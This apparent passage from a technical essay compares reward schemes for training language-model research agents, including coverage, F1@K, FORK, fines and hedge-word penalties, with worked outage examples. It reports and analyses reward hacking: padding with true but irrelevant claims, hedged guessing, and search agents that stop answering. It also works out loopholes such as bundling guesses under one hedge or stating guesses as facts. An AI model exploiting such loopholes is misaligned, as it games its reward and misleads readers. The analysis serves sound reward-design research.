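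One way around this is to pool the hits and list lengths of many reports and compute a single F1 for all of them. The same cut-off then applies to easy and hard questions. If the pooled score is 0.75, no candidate with a probability of being correct below 0.375 is worth naming for any question. Lipton and colleagues noticed nothing odd in their system's tags when they maximized a pooled F1. But they also showed that pooling makes it best to predict nothing for a rare term when the classifier has no information about it. Under the same rule, a research agent would score best by leaving the hardest questions unanswered, and an individual report would get little credit for its own quality.

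Unlike coverage, F1 gives an uninformed agent a reason to find out which candidates are right. If the agent lists all twelve equally likely candidates, its coverage reward is already 1.00, but its F1 is only 0.50. If it investigates the outage and narrows the list to the right four, its F1 doubles to 1.00. The incentive to list them all remains only on questions where the agent can't or doesn't find out which are right.

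### F1@K: recall without a checklist

All of this assumes a list of required items. When Wei and colleagues developed the SAFE fact-checking method in 2024, they also created LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers and have no such list. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, it is usually impossible to write down every claim that an ideal long answer should contain. Wei and colleagues instead chose a number, $K$, for how many supported facts a user wants. Recall rises with each supported fact until the answer has $K$ of them:

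$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

As before, $S$ is the number of supported claims and $C$ is the total number of claims. Precision is now factual precision, $S/C$, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero.

While $S$ is below $K$, the score simplifies to $2S/(K+C)$, which has the same form as the earlier formula. A new claim raises the score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Once $S$ reaches $K$, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change, so a new claim raises the score only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already listed.

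The outage report has 40 claims, of which 34 are supported. If the agent added 60 more claims, each with an even chance of being supported, the longer report would have about 64 supported claims out of 100.

| Report | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | F1@K, K = 20 | F1@K, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 claims | 34 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 100 claims | 64 | 36 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

With $K$ at 20, the short report already has enough facts for full recall, so a new claim raises the expected score only if it has a better than 85% chance of being supported. With $K$ at 100, the cut-off is only 24%, and the agent gains by adding 30 unsupported claims along with 30 supported ones. The choice of $K$ therefore determines whether the reward favors the careful report or the long one. Both values are realistic. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026)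 used 20 for biographies when comparing training methods for factual accuracy. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used 100 as part of a training signal, and its smallest model roughly doubled its number of claims.

The formula must also count only supported facts toward $K$. The formula printed in *FACTALIGN* counts all claims, so one more false claim would raise the 40-claim report's score from 0.544 to 0.549. This looks like a slip in the write-up, because the published scores fit the usual definition.

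Any particular $K$ is hard to justify. For each kind of task, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested. A model's score then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same responses. If developers recalculated $K$ this way as models became wordier, the target would rise and recall would keep rewarding longer reports. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such preset targets "inherently brittle", because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

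### Any fact, or the facts that matter

Unlike checklist recall, F1@K also gives the same credit for any supported fact. An outage report could miss all four causes and still get full recall from 20 true sentences about the payment company. The agent therefore gains from stating whatever is easiest to support, rather than from guessing which facts the author put on the checklist.

This padding is common. Amatya and colleagues found that models that answered at length made supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, depending on the model. Without credit for these claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a more varied set of questions. Those drops are probably too large, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to reject a claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also reports that models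 padded their answers when the reward combined precision with the number of supported facts.

Several newer methods again measure recall against a list of specific facts. In *VeriFact* (2025), recall is the share of a prompt's reference facts that the response supports. *LongRecall* (2025) uses a similar measure and lets several statements in a response together cover one reference fact. Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically by extracting facts from documents retrieved for the question. A language model rates each fact twice from 1 to 5, for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and the combined rating becomes the fact's weight in recall.

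Their results on 200 LongFact prompts show how longer answers can affect F1 when recall depends on specific facts, which are weighted equally here. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact, and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini had slightly higher recall (44.4% vs. 42.6%) but much lower precision (28.6% vs. 38.6%), so GPT-4o mini had the higher F1 (36.8 vs. 30.4). All the precision figures are low, partly because some true claims are counted as unsupported.

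A reference list settles how recall is measured, but the F-score also depends on which claims count towards precision. *Beyond Precision* counts a claim as good if the evidence supports it, whether or not it matches a reference fact. The earlier outage report with twelve firmly stated causes and twenty true sentences about the company would then have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the report that gives only the four likeliest causes. If only matches with the checklist counted as good, the padded report would have a precision of 4/32 and an F1 of 0.22. Jafari and colleagues check claims only against documents retrieved for the question, which should exclude some of the padding but not true background found in those documents. An F-score therefore discourages listing only if true sentences that don't help answer the question don't raise its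 precision.

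## Training on an F-score instead of coverage

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues tested this remedy by training one model on coverage and another on an F-score. Their F-score reward, FORK, uses the coverage reward to measure recall and the same checklist to measure precision. A sentence raises precision only if it is correct and needed.

### How FORK scores a response

A grader language model makes all the judgments. It divides the response into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions. It also decides which criteria the response meets, and recall is calculated from those decisions.

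The grader then goes through the criteria that the response met and picks out the units that earned each one. A unit has to supply something the criterion asks for, not just touch on its topic. Each of these criteria has one point of credit, which its matching units share equally. Write $m_{ji}$ as 1 if unit $i$ matches criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $K_j$ for the number of units that match criterion $j$. The credit of unit $i$ is the sum over all matched criteria:

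$$c_i = \sum_{j} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

If a report makes the same point in four sentences, each gets a quarter of the credit. One sentence that serves three criteria can earn up to three points. The criteria's weights don't affect this credit, so a sentence about an optional finding can earn as much as one about an essential finding.

Next, the grader reads the response with each unit's credit shown beside it and sets a threshold. Units at or above the threshold count as necessary. The threshold differs between responses because some points take longer to make than others. A good explanation might need five sentences that earn 0.2 credit each, and a threshold of 0.25 would reject them all. A unit with no credit never counts as necessary. The grader also removes necessary units that only repeat earlier ones. This step appears in the published prompt but not in the equations.

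The grader separately checks whether each unit is factually correct, regardless of whether the response needed it. Under the prompt's rule for hedges, a claim with "may" still counts as asserting that an effect is real, so the hedge "does not lower the bar". This is close to checking the claim with the hedge removed.

Precision is the share of units that pass both tests. With $n$ units, and with $N_i$ and $C_i$ equal to 1 if unit $i$ is necessary and correct,

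$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

The reward is the F-beta score of this precision and the recall.

### Six sentences about the outage

Suppose the payment outage has four equally weighted required causes: the expired certificate, the faulty configuration change, the overloaded database and a memory leak. An agent writes six sentences, and the threshold is 0.5. Hedged mentions count toward coverage.

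| Sentence | Criterion matched | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The security certificate expired at midnight, so the service rejected every payment. | Certificate | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| The renewal notice had gone to an employee who had left. | Certificate | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty configuration change then blocked the backup route. | Configuration | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The company handles payments in thirty countries. | None | 0 | No | Yes |
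| A memory leak may have contributed. | Memory leak | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A cut cable may have contributed. | None | 0 | No | No |

The report meets three of the four criteria, so its recall is 0.75. Four of its six sentences pass both tests, so its precision is 0.67. Its F1 is 0.71.

Without either guess, the report has a recall of 0.50, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.60. Adding only the memory leak raises F1 to 0.77, and adding only the cut cable lowers it to 0.55. A guess therefore improves the expected score only if it has at least a 24% chance of matching. Each unlikely guess in the earlier example had a 12.5% chance, so the agent should leave it out.

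The grader might also be unable to confirm that the memory leak contributed. The prompt lets it answer "uncertain", and a unit with that answer doesn't count as correct. The matching guess would then raise F1 only to 0.67, and a guess would need a 45% chance of matching to be worth adding.

### Shorter answers, with most of the coverage

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used, on the medical and science questions in RubricHub. Another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, graded the training responses. GPT-5.4 graded the test responses against the checklists, then compared each response with the base model's without a checklist. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. These are the medical results, with beta set to 1:

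| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate over base | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The lengths appear to be in characters. FORK's answers were 62% shorter than the coverage-trained model's, and the share of their sentences that were both correct and needed was twice as high, but they met slightly less of the checklist. With beta at 1.25, FORK matched the coverage-trained model's recall (35.8) with a precision of 49.0 and answers less than half as long.

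The paper's abstract combines these results confusingly. It describes coverage as similar, which fits a beta of 1.25 better, but the 68.0% win rate comes from a beta of 1. It also gives the starting point as 10.6%, which is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. The model trained on plain coverage won only 3.1% of comparisons.

That model seems to have written until it reached the 2,000-token limit, since 9,195 characters is roughly 2,000 tokens. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and its name, and then answered the same question several more times. On a calculus problem, it found the right answer and then added a check that contradicted it. The models trained with FORK made neither mistake on these two questions.

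The coverage reward did worse here than in the strong-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the trained model wrote 5,778 characters on average and lost 78.4% of comparisons. Some of FORK's lead therefore comes from being compared with an unusually wordy coverage-trained model. The base model is a fairer benchmark, because FORK has to improve on it to be worth the training.

In GPT-5.4's ratings from 1 to 7, FORK scored higher than the base model on completeness (5.73 versus 4.83) and safety (6.06 versus 5.46). Factual correctness stayed about level, at 4.90 for the base model and 4.81 for FORK, whereas training on coverage lowered it to 3.77.

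In science, with beta at 1.25, FORK's precision was 45.1, compared with 33.5 for coverage training and 41.8 for the base model. Its recall was a point lower than coverage training's, but its win rate was higher, at 61.5% versus 38.6%.

The models also answered questions from outside RubricHub. On HealthBench, FORK nearly matched the coverage reward's recall (25.2 against 25.9) and won 74.1% of comparisons, against 7.1% for the coverage reward. ResearchQA is a set of scholarly questions from many fields, and its questions are the closest to those people ask research agents. Recall there was 48.3 for the base model, 64.4 after coverage training and 58.9 with FORK, so FORK's gain was about a third smaller than the coverage reward's.

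### Why simpler fixes did less

Ryu and colleagues tried several other ways to discourage padding and errors. The table shows their results on the medical questions. The last three methods are versions of FORK that judge necessity differently, with beta set to 1.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
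| Coverage, heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference over the base model | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| F1, grader judges necessity directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| F1, list of faults written before training | 38.0 | 35.1 | 20.7% | 6,748 |
| F1, list of faults updated during training | 36.8 | 39.3 | 14.3% | 6,699 |

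One of the two general criteria required every part of the response to be needed, and the other required every claim to be correct. They barely helped, probably because each is all or nothing. A response with one padded sentence fails the first criterion, and adding more padding doesn't lower its score further. If all 16 responses in a GRPO group fail a criterion, that criterion has no effect on training. Both criteria also have little weight. *RubricHub* (2026) reports an average of more than 30 criteria per medical question, so two more with typical weights would make up about 6% of the total weight.

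The grader raised the weight of every absence-based criterion, meaning one that forbids or limits something, but precision was still slightly lower than with plain coverage training. A larger penalty works only against faults the checklist's author foresaw. The grader also chose the new weights separately for each response, so two responses to the same question could be scored on different scales.

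The F1 versions with lists of faults have a similar weakness. For one version, a language model compared answers from the base model and the coverage-trained model, then wrote rules against the faults it found, such as unrequested explanations. A sentence that broke none of the rules passed. FORK fails every sentence that hasn't contributed to the checklist, so nobody needs to anticipate new kinds of padding. I expect this to matter most for hedged guesses, because a rule against guessing about cables wouldn't catch a guess about memory.

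The preference reward came closest to FORK. The grader compared each response with one from the base model on coverage, correctness and necessity, and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This reward is nearly the same as the win rate used in testing, but recall rose by only 4.9 points, half as much as with FORK. Once a response reliably beats the base model's, the reward is already 1, so covering another finding doesn't increase it.

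The researchers also kept FORK's measure of precision and changed how the reward combined it with recall:

| Combination | Recall | Precision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| F-beta, beta = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| F-beta, beta = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| F-beta, beta = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

Ryu and colleagues found that under the plain average, high precision made up for low recall during training. That may not be the whole explanation, because the model trained on the plain average scored lower on that same average in testing (40.8) than the model trained on F1 (42.9). The training and test graders judged precision differently, and chance could also have played a part.

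A beta of 2 gave lower precision than 1.25 without raising recall. The lower precision fits the earlier rule for when to add a candidate. At these scores, the cut-off is about 0.16 for a beta of 1.25 and 0.07 for a beta of 2, so the higher beta lets in more weak candidates. Recall may have had little room to rise, since even pure coverage training reached only 35.7.

### How much the win rates depend on the judge

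GPT-5.4 compared the answers using the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which tell judges to mark down long lists with several errors. When Ryu and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with a different prompt, FORK's win rate against the base model rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, so its advantage doesn't depend on the original wording.

The ranking of the other methods did depend on the prompt. The version with a list of faults written before training had a win rate of 20.7% under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second, slightly ahead of FORK with a beta of 1. Its answers were nearly twice as long as FORK's, so the second prompt probably penalized length much less. The researchers left the coverage-trained models out of the second comparison because they had done so badly in the first, so it is unclear how often those models would have won. FORK's higher precision is better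 established than the size of its lead in win rate.

### Guesses that can still pass

A hedged guess that matches a criterion can pass every test in FORK. The grader that matches sentences with criteria must use the earlier coverage verdicts, even where its own would differ. If "a memory leak may have contributed" was generously counted as covering a criterion, the sentence raises recall and also gets the match it needs to count as necessary. It then has to pass only the factual check, which it does if the grader recognizes it as true. The test grader is even more lenient with matching guesses, because its prompt allows the checklist itself as support for a claim.

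Sentence-sized units also leave a loophole. Suppose the agent adds all eight long shots to the outage report in one sentence: "A memory leak, a cut cable or any of six other faults may have contributed." The factual check should reject that sentence because most of the faults had nothing to do with the outage, but it counts as only one failed unit. If one fault matches the checklist, recall rises to 0.75, precision falls to 0.60 and F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.67. The sentence is worth adding if the chance of at least one match is 45% or more, and eight independent one-in-eight chances give about 66%. Dividing the sentence into separate claims would close the loophole. The grader may sometimes do this, since one of the published prompts describes units as sentences, list items and clauses.

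The same factual check can also penalize honest doubt, because a grader that looks for a confirmed effect would mark "the certificate or the database may have caused the outage" as uncertain. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how many hedged guesses their models made, so the experiment shows that FORK reduces padding and errors but only suggests that it reduces hedged guesses.

A unit counts as necessary only if the checklist needs it, so a real cause that the checklist's author overlooked lowers precision as much as a wrong guess. To test the necessity labels, the researchers took 723 units from 40 responses and removed the ones labelled unnecessary first. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. This is a useful check that the matching works, but because the labels come from the checklist, it can't show whether a reader would have missed the deleted units.

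The grader is another weak point. On the 40 responses, its judgments of factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with the majority judgment of three frontier models. When the researchers asked it directly whether a sentence was necessary, the correlation was only 0.53, which is why they used credits instead. They didn't separately test how well it matches sentences with criteria.

For research agents, a developer would also have to give the factual grader the cited documents, as the claim rewards in Thomson do. FORK's grader relies on its own knowledge and answers "uncertain" when it can't confirm a specific figure. That is workable for common medical questions, but a research agent is most useful when it finds a recent or obscure fact, which the grader is unlikely to be able to confirm. The experiment also involved no searching and used a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current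 standards, so the results may not carry over to the models that companies use for long reports.

### Rewards with a closed source

Precision is easier to check when a single source contains everything the text should cover. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o extracted the claims from each conversation. Recall was the share of these claims that the note contained, and precision was the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. The reward was the F1 of the two, multiplied by 10.

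On held-out conversations, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a separate set of conversations, GPT-5 judged the trained model's notes to be more complete and concise, but about equal in factual accuracy.

Hedges are less of a problem here because the grader can compare them with the source. If the doctor says a cough may be asthma, a note that says "possible asthma" is accurate, and one that says "asthma" should fail. The reward doesn't measure whether a claim is needed, but a note can only gain precision by repeating something from the conversation. A research agent can draw on the whole web, so the same reward would let it add much more true but useless material.

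Video captions fall between these cases because a video contains more true details than any caption needs. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked each claim in a caption against the video and matched the supported ones with claims from a reference caption. For precision, they gave full credit for a match, half credit for a true detail missing from the reference, and no credit for an unsupported claim. This is more lenient than FORK, which gives no credit for anything outside the checklist.

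True but unmatched details could also raise recall, but only up to a limit. Let $M$ be the number of matched claims, $E$ the number of true extras and $T$ the number of reference claims. With half credit for extras, recall is

$$R = \frac{M + 0.5\min(E,\, T-M)}{T + 0.5\min(E,\, T-M)}$$

Extra claims therefore count only up to the number of reference claims the caption missed. For an outage report with three of the four required causes and 50 true background claims, the formula gives a recall of 0.78. Without the limit, recall would be 0.97, although the report lacks a cause. Gao and colleagues found that without this limit their model could raise recall by adding correct but redundant details.

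They used a weighted average of precision (70%) and recall (30%), and subtracted a penalty for captions with too many claims. On the DREAM-1K benchmark, precision rose from 31.4 before reinforcement learning to 48.2 after it, and recall fell from 38.8 to 36.3. This resembles the trade-off that Ryu and colleagues saw with a plain average. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which aims to make long answers more factual, also states its objective as a weighted sum of recall and precision.

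In the caption experiment, training on recall alone also raised precision, from 31.4 to 36.4. This may be partly because the reward gave credit only for claims that the video supported. The experiment used only one training run per reward, so small differences between rewards could be due to chance.

*EgoCaptioner* (2026) builds the reference list for its caption reward from facts in captions and body-position data, and removes duplicates so that one movement doesn't count twice in recall. Checklists can also contain duplicates. If two criteria both cover the expired certificate, one sentence matches both, and FORK credits it twice.

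### F-scores in search agents

Developers have used F-scores to train search agents, but they applied them to short answers, sets of documents and citations. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares an F1 reward, which gives partial credit for short answers, with a reward for exact matches. Agents trained with the F1 reward scored lower, even on F1 itself (47.1 against 49.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model).

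The main reason was that the agent increasingly stopped answering, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Under F1, a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer trying. Xu and colleagues fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent didn't search and another 0.1 if it didn't answer, which raised the test score to 52.5.

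In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used F-beta to train an agent that collects documents for another model to read. They set beta to 2, the value that did poorly in FORK, but an unneeded document does less harm than an unneeded claim, because the second model can ignore it and the agent can keep at most 30 documents. An empty collection scores −0.2, which guards against the failure that Xu and colleagues found. The agent's collections contained an average of 73% of the relevant documents across eight benchmarks, but the headline results measure only recall, so they don't show how many irrelevant documents it kept.

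The citation reward in *DeepRubric* is closer to report writing, and it also uses F1. For each cited claim, Zhu and colleagues define recall as how well the sources support the claim and precision as whether those sources are relevant to it. Both concern the citations, so a well-sourced paragraph about the history of security certificates would get full marks even if the reader didn't need it to understand the outage.

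## Penalties for hedging and limits on how much may be listed

To use an F-score, a developer needs a grader that can judge every claim in a report. More direct remedies are to limit how much a report may list, subtract points for wrong claims or for hedges, or rewrite the checklist. School examiners faced the same problem long before AI developers did, with students who wrote down every answer that might be right in the hope that some would match.

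### What examiners do with extra answers

The biology mark scheme for AQA's *GCSE Combined Science* (2022), an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16, penalises errors when a student gives more answers than a question asks for. Under its rule that "right + wrong = wrong", each error cancels one correct answer, and a student whose errors equal or exceed the marks available gets no marks.

In one of the examples, students must name two magnetic materials. "Iron, steel, tin" earns one mark out of two because tin isn't magnetic. "Cobalt, nickel, nail" earns both marks because the examiner ignores "nail" as neutral. The rule therefore penalizes wrong guesses but not neutral additions. In the revision guide *Questions with Specific Instructions (AQA A Level Biology)*, Brindle explains that the rule stops students from guessing as many ideas as they can.

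The rule applies only when a student gives more answers than the question asks for, so the best strategy is to give exactly the number requested. Suppose an exam asked for four causes of the payment outage. A student who named three right causes and a wrong one would get three marks. If the student added a fifth cause that was also wrong, the rule, read literally, would cancel one right answer for each error, leaving one mark. A student who listed all twelve candidate causes would make eight errors and get no marks.

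Examiners also penalize contradictions in answers that aren't lists. In AQA's *Exploring common misunderstandings in GCSE science* (2023), a booklet for teachers, a student correctly mentions the transfer of electrons but loses the mark by adding that something "repels protons".

Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* distinguishes two labels for wrong answers in a mark scheme. A wrong answer labelled NOT cancels a correct answer given alongside it, while the examiner disregards one labelled IGNORE. Whoever writes the mark scheme has to foresee a wrong answer to label it, as with absence-based criteria in a checklist.

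Cambridge's science mark schemes also have a different rule for lists. If a question asks for two reasons, the examiner marks the first two and may ignore the rest, unless a later answer contradicts an earlier one. Two contradictory answers count as a single wrong answer. A student who claimed both that the backup server never started and that it ran out of memory after starting would get no credit for either.

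A developer could copy the limit by telling a research agent to name at most five causes and grading only the first five. The agent would then gain by choosing its five most likely candidates, which is a large improvement on listing twelve. But it would have no reason to name fewer than five. In the outage example, the fifth cause would have a one-in-eight chance of being right.

A limit is also easier to set in an exam, because the examiner knows how many answers there are and can put the number in the question. A user who asks why a payment service failed usually doesn't know whether there were two causes or seven. A limit set too low would force the agent to leave out real causes, and one set too high would let it add guesses. In a prose report, someone also has to decide what counts as one answer.

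### A length allowance in place of precision

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, faced the same difficulty in 2003 with questions of the form "Who is X?" and "What is X?". For each question, an assessor listed "nuggets", separate facts that a definition might contain, and marked some as vital. Recall was the share of the vital nuggets that a system's response included.

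Precision was harder to measure. Voorhees (2003) explained in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* that assessors could tell which nuggets a response contained but couldn't reliably count all the separate facts in it. Without that count, precision had no denominator, so the organizers used the response's length as a rough substitute. A reader would presumably prefer the shorter of two responses that contain the same facts.

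Each matched nugget, vital or not, gave the response an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. With $m$ matched nuggets and a response of $\ell$ characters, precision was

$$P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell \le 100m \\ \dfrac{100m}{\ell} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The final score was an F-beta with a beta of 5 in 2003 and 3 in 2004, so recall counted far more than precision. A response that contained every vital nugget but was three times its allowed length would score 0.93 with a beta of 5 and 0.83 with a beta of 3.

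This measure works reasonably well against systems that copy whole sentences from news articles, because surplus sentences take up a lot of space. Short guesses take up much less. If an outage report lists all twelve causes in about 25 characters each, it uses about 300 characters. Its four matches give it an allowance of 400, or 100 per match, which is enough for the match itself and three wrong guesses. The report therefore gets perfect precision and recall, although eight of the twelve causes are wrong.

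A report that names only the four required causes but explains each in 300 characters uses 1,200 characters and has a precision of 0.33. The allowance therefore favors the bare list over the explanation. A tight token limit has the same weakness.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine for each wrong claim puts a price on guessing directly. Suppose a candidate that matches the checklist earns 1 point and a candidate that doesn't match loses $c$ points. Listing a candidate with a chance $p$ of matching changes the expected score by $p - c(1-p)$. This is positive if

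$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a fine of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.09, so the agent gains by listing the eight long shots, which each have a 0.125 chance. With a fine of 0.25, the cut-off is 0.20, so listing them lowers the expected score. Listing them breaks even at a fine of 1/7, or about 0.14. The table gives the expected points for the three versions of the outage report, assuming that the grader recognizes every match and every miss.

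| Causes named | Expected hits | Expected misses | Points, c = 0.1 | Points, c = 0.25 | Points, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Top four | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| All twelve | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.20 | 2.00 | −4.00 |

A penalty of 1 point resembles the AQA rule, since one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Adding a claim then raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 50% likely to be right. A developer can also choose the penalty based on the confidence that a reader would want. To discourage claims that are less than 80% likely to be right, the penalty has to be 4 points.

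The same arithmetic applies to multiple-choice tests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes negative marking, in which a right answer to a question with $n$ options earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $1/(n-1)$, and a blank scores zero. Putting that penalty into the formula gives a cut-off of $1/n$, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. With five options, the penalty is 0.25 and a blind guess scores zero on average. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, which is above the 20% cut-off, and so should guess.

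The test's author can calculate this penalty because the number of options is fixed. Research questions have no fixed number of options, so the penalty must instead reflect how much harm a wrong claim does compared with the benefit of a right one, which differs between a medical question and a brainstorming session.

Telling a model about a penalty for wrong answers doesn't necessarily make it cautious. *Check The Scoreboard* gave 31 language models instructions that explained negative marking and let them decline to answer. They rarely declined on the two easier sets of questions, and the GPT models rarely declined at all. The models ranked about the same as they did by ordinary accuracy. But they weren't trained on this score, so the experiment can't show how they would behave if the penalty had been part of their reward.

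One advantage of a fixed penalty over an F-score is that the cut-off doesn't fall when the rest of the report is poor. An agent that considers all twelve causes equally likely should list them all under F1, but under a penalty of 1 it should list none, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being correct. That may be too strict. If the logs are lost, a reader might well want to see the possibilities, but the agent scores more by leaving them out. If the developer doesn't let the reward fall below zero, an agent that expects to score nothing again has an incentive to guess, because wrong guesses can't lower its score.

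GRPO can distort the penalty just as it distorts an F-beta score. If the reports in a group differ only in one extra guess, even a penalty of 0.01 discourages any guess that is less likely than not to be right. The size of the penalty matters more when the reports differ in many other ways.

A more serious problem is that the grader might not charge the fine. Let $h$ be the chance that the judge credits a matching candidate when the report hedges it, as before, and let $g$ be the chance that it fines a hedged candidate that is wrong. The cut-off becomes

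$$p > \frac{gc}{h + gc}$$

A judge may reasonably decide that "a cut cable may have contributed" isn't a false statement. If it accepts 80% of hedged matches but fines only 30% of hedged misses, a fine of 0.25 has a cut-off of 0.09, and listing long shots raises the expected score again. If it never fines a hedged claim, the cut-off is zero no matter how large the fine is. An agent can avoid the fine by adding "may", which is a reason to penalize hedges themselves.

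### Fining hedges in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this while training a model to write detailed image captions. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between each caption and a reference caption. It then checks each difference against the image, so a true detail missing from the reference doesn't count as an error. The judge rates every error as minor (style), medium (an omission) or major (a false claim), and the reward falls as the caption's errors, weighted by severity, increase relative to those of the reference.

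Changing these weights shows what happens when false claims become more expensive. The table gives average results on 160 images that people had described.

| Weights for style, omission, false claim | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for false claims rose, the model made fewer false claims but left out more facts. The weight for omissions also rose, but more slowly. The cut-off formula predicts this trade-off, in which each increase in the penalty for false claims removes some correct claims along with the false ones.

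A captioning model could avoid errors by hedging, so *ClaimDiff-RL* counters this with a rule in the judge's instructions and a formula. Under the rule, if the image clearly shows that an awning is red, the judge counts "red or orange" and "possibly red" as errors. If the image is too unclear to tell, the judge may accept the hedge.

The formula works on the caption's wording and ignores the image. Software counts matches with a list of hedging expressions, such as "possibly", "seems", "might be", "around", "hard to tell" and "A or B". Each caption may contain one such expression per 90 words without penalty. For every further one, the software multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905:

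$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-0.1 \max(0,\; n_{\text{hedge}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

A 270-word caption can contain three hedges without penalty. If it contains eight, the five extra hedges reduce its reward to 61% of what it would otherwise be.

The formula reduced hedging. Hedges made up 1.75% of the words in captions from a model trained without it and 0.89% from a model trained with it. In a 250-word caption, that is about 4.4 hedges without the formula and 2.2 with it, and the formula allows two at that length without a penalty. The model seems to have learned to hedge about as often as it could without being penalized.

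Halving the number of hedges made the captions sound more certain, but it did not clearly make them more accurate. With the formula, the average caption had 1.52 false claims and 0.80 missing facts, compared with 1.60 and 0.76 without it. Those differences are small for 160 images, and a third measure, which subtracts the reference caption's errors from the model's, worsened from 0.52 to 0.68.

### What counting hedge words misses

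An agent writing a research report can easily avoid a penalty based on counting hedging words. The list of expressions includes "possibly" but not "possible", so an agent could put twelve bare names under the heading "Possible causes" without penalty. It could also use "one theory is", "candidates include" or "investigators have not excluded" without penalty. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges as a limitation that its software doesn't recognize some hedging.

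The count also depends on how the agent arranges its guesses. Suppose a developer applies the formula to a plain coverage reward, the judge accepts every hedged match, and the outage report has used up its free hedges. The report states the four likeliest causes firmly and can then add the eight long shots in several ways:

| How the report adds the eight long shots | Extra hedges | Expected reward |
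|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0 | 0.75 |
| A separate "may have contributed" for each | 8 | 0.45 |
| One sentence, "Any of these eight may have contributed" | 1 | 0.90 |
| States them all as facts | 0 | 1.00 |

The formula deters the agent only from hedging each of the eight guesses separately. The agent scores better if it covers all eight with one hedge, and best if it states them as facts, which is the worst outcome for the reader. It can also pad the report, since every 90 words allow another hedge without penalty. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* treats false claims as major errors, so the model can't raise its score as easily by stating guesses as facts. A word count is therefore safer when combined with a check on each claim than when used alone.

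A penalty for hedging is most likely to wrongly punish people who write about uncertain subjects. An honest 1,800-word report on an outage whose logs are lost might contain 40 hedges. The formula allows it 20 without penalty, so its reward would fall to about 14% of the original. A report that firmly stated one randomly chosen cause would keep its full reward.

Some of the listed words often don't express doubt. "Around midnight" and "about 4,000 payments" are ordinary approximations, and "the error appears in the server log" states a fact. Since the matching ignores capitalization, a simple search for "may" would also count every date in May.

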